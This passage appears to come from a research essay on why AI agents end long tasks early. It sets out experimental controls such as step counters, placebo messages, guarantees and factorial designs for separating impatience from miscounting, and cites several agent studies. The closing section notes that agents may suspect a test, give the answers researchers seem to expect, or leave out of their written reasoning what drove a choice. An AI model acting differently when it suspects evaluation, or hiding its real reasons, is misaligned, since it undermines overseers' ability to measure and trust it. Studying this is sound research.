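Claude Opus 4.7 shows the contrast most clearly. It nearly always chose the ten-year investment when no deadline ruled it out, but on AutoLab's research and engineering tasks, it ended most of its runs with time left.

The model looks patient when the prompt states the time and short-sighted when it has to keep track of time itself. A tracking failure would fit this contrast, and so would stopping early because the model mistakenly believes the task is complete. In both cases, the model's answers when the time is stated would reflect a real preference, which a different error would hide in long tasks.

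The answers may also have little to do with how the model acts. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they give in response to general prompts with their decisions in concrete situations. A hypothetical choice about money falls somewhere between the two, because the model makes a choice but gains or loses nothing by it and is often advising someone else. In a long task, the agent has to notice without being told that it could, for example, give up two points now to gain five in six hours. A habit learned in training may end the run before the agent notices this.

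A rough comparison across model families gives some support to this second reading. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had one of the highest implied interest rates and GPT-5 had one of the lower ones, but their successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, stopped equally early on AutoLab. If patience about money determined when agents stop, GPT-5.5 should have continued longer. The interest rates and stopping times come from different model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

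Fish and colleagues also report a small result from a task in which agents had 100 attempts to find the best way to spend an equipment budget. Some agents kept resubmitting plans they had already tried. To check whether Gemini 1.5 Pro did this because it expected far fewer attempts, the researchers told it the total and pointed it to a tool that gave the current attempt number. The share of new plans fell from 46% to 26% at medium difficulty and rose from 35% to 41% at the hardest level. Not knowing how many attempts it had therefore cannot be the whole reason the model repeated plans. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was weak even among the models tested, and it may not have used the information it was given.

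## Controls that separate miscounting from impatience

Two small changes to the investment offer can distinguish agents that refuse it for different reasons. The offer was to give up 3 units now for 1 unit at each of the 20 remaining steps. The patient agent that believes only 2 steps remain declines it, and so does the agent that counts correctly but has a discount factor of 0.7.

Suppose the harness adds a correct counter showing 20 steps left. The patient agent now values the investment at 20 and accepts, while the impatient agent still values it at 2.33 and declines. Now suppose there is no counter, but each payoff rises from 1 to 1.4. The patient agent declines because it expects only two payoffs, worth 2.8 in total, while the impatient agent values the 20 payoffs at about 3.26 and accepts.

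A payoff of 1.4 suits only these two agents. A payoff above 1.5 would persuade the patient agent as well, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would need a payoff of about 2, so researchers would have to try a range of payoffs.

A patient agent that expects a 30% risk of interruption at every step responds to both changes exactly as the impatient agent does. Telling them apart requires a guarantee that the run will last all 20 steps, which raises the patient agent's valuation from 2.33 to 20 and leaves the impatient agent's unchanged.

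Records of when agents stop cannot replace these changes. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that even knowing each person's exact probability of stopping reveals nothing about the discount factor on its own. A researcher would also need data on what continuing was worth, or an assumption about the mathematical form of the payoffs. The investment offer supplies such data because it states the payoffs.

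### Why a change in behaviour is stronger evidence than no change

If a correct counter makes an agent accept an offer it had refused, impatience cannot have been the only reason for the refusal, because the counter doesn't change the payoffs or their dates. The agent probably had the wrong count or ignored a correct one it already had. If the counter makes no difference, the agent may be impatient, but it may also expect to be interrupted or be ignoring the counter, as Ramp's coding agents did.

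An agent can also hold a correct belief and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a small open model in a grid maze where it had to fetch a key and pass a locked door. The model saw the whole map at every step. In three failures they describe, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An agent could likewise report that 20 steps remain and still choose as if there were 2.

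Lowering the investment's price from 3 to 1.5 helps distinguish an impatient agent from one that ignores the step counter. Suppose some runs have 20 steps left and others have 2, with a correct counter in both. An impatient agent that reads the counter values the investment at 2.33 with 20 steps left and 1.19 with 2 left, so it accepts only with 20 left. An agent that ignores the counter and always assumes 2 steps remain values the investment at 2 in both cases, so it accepts both times. If an agent responds to the counter at the lower price but still refuses to pay 3 with 20 steps left, it is unlikely to be ignoring the counter. It could still be allowing for a possible interruption, so the guarantee remains necessary.

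### Counters and placebo reminders

Giving the agent a correct counter mainly tests whether it lacked the count. The result can mislead because the agent may take "20 steps left" as a request to use all 20, or start to wrap up whenever it sees a small number.

A false counter tests whether the number affects the agent's decision. An agent that accepts when it sees "20 steps left" should decline when it sees "2 steps left", even if 20 remain. If it accepts both times, it may be responding to the reminder rather than the count. The enlarged context window that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early was an accidental false counter, since it changed the apparent budget but not the rewards.

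In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) demonstrate another weakness of comparing agents that see a counter with agents that don't. They gave an open coding model 136 small program repairs, four times in each condition. The token cap in this part of the study left room for roughly two attempts.

| Condition | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No cap enforced, no message | 73.5% |
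| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
| Cap enforced, no message | 53.5% |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% |

Stating the enforced cap appeared to help by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, a statistically significant gain. But an unrelated placebo sentence, which said the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations, helped by 7.2 points. A countdown at every turn also did no better than a neutral line at every turn (58.0% vs. 58.7% success). Without the placebo, the researchers could have credited the budget information with an effect that any added sentence might have had.

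The experiment tested only one placebo sentence, whose mention of evaluations may have affected the model. It also measured successful repairs, not choices between early and late rewards, and two attempts leave little to plan. The results therefore don't show that counters are useless to agents on long tasks, but they do show that an investment test should compare its counter with neutral messages of the same length, preferably several.

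The repeated time limit would not separate miscounting from impatience, because agents could misread it. The urgency line from the job negotiations would not work either, because agents could simply obey it.

### The same limit in steps and in seconds

If an agent does well under a step limit and badly under an equivalent time limit, a general inability to do the task is unlikely to be the cause. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) includes such a comparison in the job negotiations described earlier, but under the turn limit, a long message also used no more of the limit than a short one.

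In a fairer version, the harness would make every step last exactly 30 seconds, so that 20 steps always take ten minutes and a long reply uses no extra time. It would tell half the agents that they have 20 steps and the other half that they have ten minutes. A patient agent that counts steps well but misjudges time would invest only when given the number of steps, while an impatient agent would decline in both cases. Fixing the length of a step also makes discounting by the step equivalent to discounting by the second.

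This comparison can mislead if the agents react to the size of the number, since "600 seconds" may sound more generous than "20 steps". Some runs could state the time in minutes to check for this. Nabi and colleagues propose repeating their study with limits on rounds, because agents can count rounds exactly but cannot count tokens reliably.

### Asking for the agent's estimate

A researcher can find out how many steps an agent believes remain by copying the run at the moment of the offer and asking the copy, which leaves the original undisturbed. Lin and colleagues queried replays of logged runs in much the same way. If the original declines the offer, a wrong count is a good explanation when the copy answers "2", while impatience becomes more likely when it answers "20".

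Asking the copy for its estimate may make it count for the first time, so a correct answer shows only that the agent could work out the number, and it may not have done so when it chose. To check this, the researcher can make the offer to the copy right after it gives its estimate. If the copies then accept while the originals decline, the originals probably never kept a count.

It is also safer to ask the agent for its estimate before it starts reasoning, because a later estimate may be influenced by a decision the agent has already made. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model's reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, long before the model stated a choice.

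### A one-shot version

A single question can state the investment's price and all twenty payoffs, and specify that nothing will interrupt them. As with the money questions, a model that then turns down the investment suggests impatience, provided that it also passes a competence test. In that test, which is like the earlier one with fixed interest rates, the prompt tells the model what discount factor to use.

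Acceptance is harder to interpret because a model may answer a single question one way and act differently during a long run. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three open models' answers to one-shot questions with their choices in games of one to five rounds. The models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own when answering the questions, but gave it almost no weight in the games.

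The difference persisted in the last round of the games, when there was nothing left to plan for or discount, so limited foresight cannot fully explain it. These preferences concern sharing rather than time, but patience may be just as unstable between the two settings. A model that accepts the one-shot investment can choose patiently, but it may not do so during a run.

### Varied horizons and forced continuation

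Researchers can vary the real number of steps left without deceiving anyone. Suppose the prompt states the step cap once and the offer comes later. An agent that is 20 steps into a 40-step run has as many steps left as one that is 10 steps into a 30-step run. If it accepts less often in the longer run, it may be treating the length of the transcript as a sign that the end is near. It may also handle long transcripts poorly in general, so researchers also need a version with a counter for comparison.

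An impatient agent may track its horizon perfectly but hardly respond to it. With a discount factor of 0.7, it values the investment at 2.06 with 6 steps left and at 2.33 with 20. Researchers therefore need horizons as short as 2 or 3 steps to see whether such an agent is tracking the steps left.

Forced continuation removes the agent's choice. The harness can make the investment for the agent or prevent it from ending the run. If the agent then uses the later steps well, it did not decline to invest or continue for lack of ability or opportunity. This does not show whether it was impatient, because an impatient agent can use those steps just as well. Some agents will also idle until the time is up, as some did in AgentTime, and an instruction to continue may change how they work.

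The researcher can learn more by offering to buy back the investment partway through. With 10 steps left, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 should sell the remaining payoffs for anything above 2.27, barely less than it would have asked at the start. A patient agent that expected only 2 payoffs has received 10 by then. If it learns from this, it should expect more and raise its price. An agent that never changes its price may be impatient or may have failed to learn.

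### Planning skill

An agent may know the count and care about later rewards but fail to work out where an early choice leads. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* by changing only the planning method and keeping the model, the agent and the scoring of moves the same. Their agents answered questions by following links between facts in a database. Some first moves scored well immediately but led away from the answer.

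| Planning method | How it chooses a move | First moves that were traps | Runs that recovered from their first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Takes the best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | Keeps the partial paths with the best scores so far | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | Simulates a short way ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | Simulates several futures and uses their outcomes to revise the value of earlier moves | 17.8% | 29.7% |

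Beam search considered more paths than the single-step method but fell into traps more often, because it still ranked paths by immediate scores. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the first move was a trap, so most of the difference came from the first choice. With FLARE, the remaining failures mainly involved too little exploration, going in circles, or stopping before reaching an answer.

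The single-step method is short-sighted by design because it takes the best immediate score, regardless of what the model might have planned. The study shows that a planning method can produce apparent myopia, but not how far ahead an unaided model plans. Lookahead also adds up future scores without discounting them, so it would make even an impatient model look patient.

For the investment test, a planning aid should lay out the consequences and leave the choice to the agent, for example by listing the agent's reward at each of the 20 steps with and without the investment. That list also reveals the number of steps, so its effect should be compared with that of a correct counter alone. If the agent invests with the list but not with the counter alone, it probably couldn't work out the consequences itself. If it declines even with the list, it is more likely to be impatient.

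### Ability that an agent does not use

Agents sometimes have a skill and fail to use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with standard capability tests, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn the difference into a score:

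(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of measured skills − random result)

A score of 1 means that the agent used all the relevant ability it had shown, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In the tests, the agent worked with blocks whose heights it could measure as often as it liked, with a random error each time. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Picking at random gives 15 cm on average, the agent's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

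Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Text length did not explain the decline. Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

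To apply this method to the investment, an experimenter would first test whether an agent can value 20 payoffs when that is its only task, then offer it the investment during a run. If the agent did much worse during the run, that would rule out a simple lack of skill. It would not identify the cause, since impatience, a lost count or a habit of finishing quickly could each keep the agent from using that skill.

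### Short answers and finished work

Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained their models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, and that this habit could conflict with the goal in the prompt. A long-term investment often takes more text than a quick fix, so an agent with this habit would look impatient.

A researcher can separate impatience from a habit of brevity by reversing the usual link between length and delay. In one version, the early reward takes a single command and the late reward takes 200 lines of code. In the other, the early reward takes 200 lines and the late reward takes a single command and a long wait. An impatient agent chooses the early reward both times, while an agent with a habit of brevity chooses the option that takes less writing. The habit may be a real preference, but it would concern effort rather than time.

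Testing whether an agent stopped because it thought its work was finished requires giving it information about the task, not just the clock. On a ten-hour task, the researcher could tell some agents how much time is left, some what score other runs have reached, some both, and some neither. An agent that wrongly thinks its work is finished should continue when it learns that higher scores are possible, while learning only the time left should make little difference.

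An impatient agent might also respond to the higher score if it could improve quickly, so the test works best on tasks where earlier runs needed hours to make further gains. Agents may also read a higher score as a demand to keep trying, so the other agents should receive a line that asks for their best work without mentioning a score.

### A full factorial design

Changing one thing at a time can miss an agent with two problems, so a factorial design tests every combination. Here, the counter, the payoff of 1.4 and the guarantee would each be present or absent, making eight conditions. A neutral message would replace the counter or the guarantee when it is absent. The table gives each agent's predicted decision at a price of 3 in seven of these conditions.

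| Agent | No change | Counter | Payoff of 1.4 | Guarantee | Counter and payoff | Counter and guarantee | Payoff and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, believes 2 steps remain | Decline | Accept | Decline | Decline | Accept | Accept | Decline |
| γ = 0.7, correct count | Decline | Decline | Accept | Decline | Accept | Decline | Accept |
| Patient, correct count, expects a 30% risk per step | Decline | Decline | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
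| Patient, believes 2 steps remain, expects a 30% risk per step | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Accept | Accept | Decline |
| γ = 0.8, believes 6 steps remain | Decline | Accept | Accept | Decline | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Patient, believes 2 steps remain, ignores all messages | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |

With all three changes, every agent except the last accepts. The agent that both miscounts and expects that it may be interrupted does not accept under any single change, so a researcher who tested the changes only separately might conclude that it was very impatient. The counter and the guarantee together raise its valuation from 1.19 to 20.

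An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would also decline in all eight conditions, since even the higher payoffs are worth only 1.4 to it. Repeating the offer at a price of 1.5 would distinguish it from the agent that ignores messages, because that agent expects 2 and would accept. The planning aid, the reversed lengths and the information about other runs are better left for follow-up experiments, since adding all three here would increase the number of conditions from eight to 64.

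### Fitting patience and horizon together

Real agents will be less consistent than the table, so researchers need a model that allows for noise. Suppose each payoff is worth *v*, the agent expects *H* more steps, and it sees a risk *q* of interruption at each one. Its valuation is

V = v × (d + d^2 + … + d^H), where d = γ(1 − q)

If the price is *c*, the chance that it accepts can be written as

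P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V − c)))

where β measures how consistently the agent follows its valuation. At β = 0, it chooses at random. One more parameter, *w*, gives the probability that the agent uses a counter when it has one. With probability *w*, the model replaces *H* with the number shown. A guarantee that the agent believes sets *q* to zero.

Offers of a single payoff make the discount factor γ and the perceived horizon *H* easier to separate. An agent with γ = 0.8 that expects 6 steps should pay up to 0.80 for 1 unit at the next step, 0.41 at four steps away, 0.26 at six, and nothing at seven. The researcher can estimate γ from the gradual fall in price and *H* from the sudden drop to zero. If the agent is unsure when the run will end, the drop becomes gradual and starts to resemble discounting. The researcher then has to compare prices with and without the counter and guarantee. When both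 are in place and the agent believes them, only its own discount factor lowers the price it will pay for later payoffs.

Abels and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to their games, estimating a discount factor along with the chance that the agent plans only one step ahead, the noise in its choices, its tendency to repeat its last move, and random lapses. They assume that the agent knows how many rounds remain. In the investment test, the same assumption could make a miscount look like a low discount factor or a lack of planning. They acknowledge that fitting everything jointly is not guaranteed to separate preferences from decision-making uniquely, and that wrong expectations about a partner could distort the preference estimates.

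Economists face similar limits with human data, and they often rely on something that changes the future without changing today's payoff. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that this generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add present bias and find that the data usually identify the discount factors in principle, but that precise estimates are hard to get. Experiments on agents have an advantage because the researcher sets every payoff and horizon. Even so, researchers should report the full range of γ and *H* values that fit, since reporting only the best pair may hide many others along the break-even curve.

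The fitting method also needs testing. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to each of two known levels of risk aversion and checked that their method recovered both from choices that weren't in the training data. A similar check could train one copy of a model to discount at 0.7 and another to act as if 2 steps remained. If the method can't tell those copies apart, its result for an ordinary agent is weak evidence of either impatience or miscounting.

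### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the smallest effect of interest is a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%. The usual estimate of the number of runs in each condition is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)^2

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Here, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384.

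Supporting the impatience explanation requires showing that the counter makes little or no difference, which takes slightly more data. If the true effect is zero and about half the offers succeed, a standard equivalence test needs about 428 runs per condition for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 10 percentage points or more in either direction. Running each of 108 scenarios four times per condition would give 432 runs per condition, or 3,456 across the eight conditions.

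Using the same scenarios in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between scenarios then cancel out. Nabi and colleagues had 544 runs per condition in their main comparison, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. With unrelated runs, the margin would have been about 5.8 points, and reaching 3.5 would have taken nearly three times as many runs. The same reduction would bring the investment test down to about 1,200 runs, but it may not carry over, so it should be tested in a pilot.

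The pilot should also be used to set the prices, because the test can't detect much if nearly every agent declines in every condition. A countdown's effect was hard to detect for the same reason in negotiators that almost never reached a deal. The main comparison should be named before the data for it are collected, as Nabi and colleagues did, because testing every pair of conditions would eventually produce a difference by chance. The natural choice is the counter against a neutral message at the original payoff.

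### Agents that suspect a test or doubt the counter

A choice between 3 units now and 20 later resembles a textbook problem, so a model may match it to that type of problem and give the answer researchers seem to expect. The investment is less obvious when it is part of ordinary work, like the time-saving script in the original example. Neutral messages should not mention evaluations unless every condition does, because the mention could itself change the model's choice.

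An agent may also disbelieve a false counter, especially if it can number its own turns or check a clock. It would then behave like an agent that ignores the counter. Asking a copy of the run for the count can help distinguish the two, because an agent that disbelieves the counter may report its own figure. However, the copy may simply repeat the displayed number. A false counter can also make an agent distrust later ones, so it should come last in a run. Shortening some runs and displaying the true number avoids the problem.

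A guarantee also fails if the agent doubts it, because the agent would still look impatient. One remedy is to make the payoffs independent of the run, for instance by having the script keep working for the user after the agent stops.

The main analysis should keep every run, including those in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning, and report how often such remarks appear in each condition. If the counter itself makes agents suspicious, discarding these runs would remove more from one condition than from another and distort the comparison. An agent that makes no such remark may still have suspected a test, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice.
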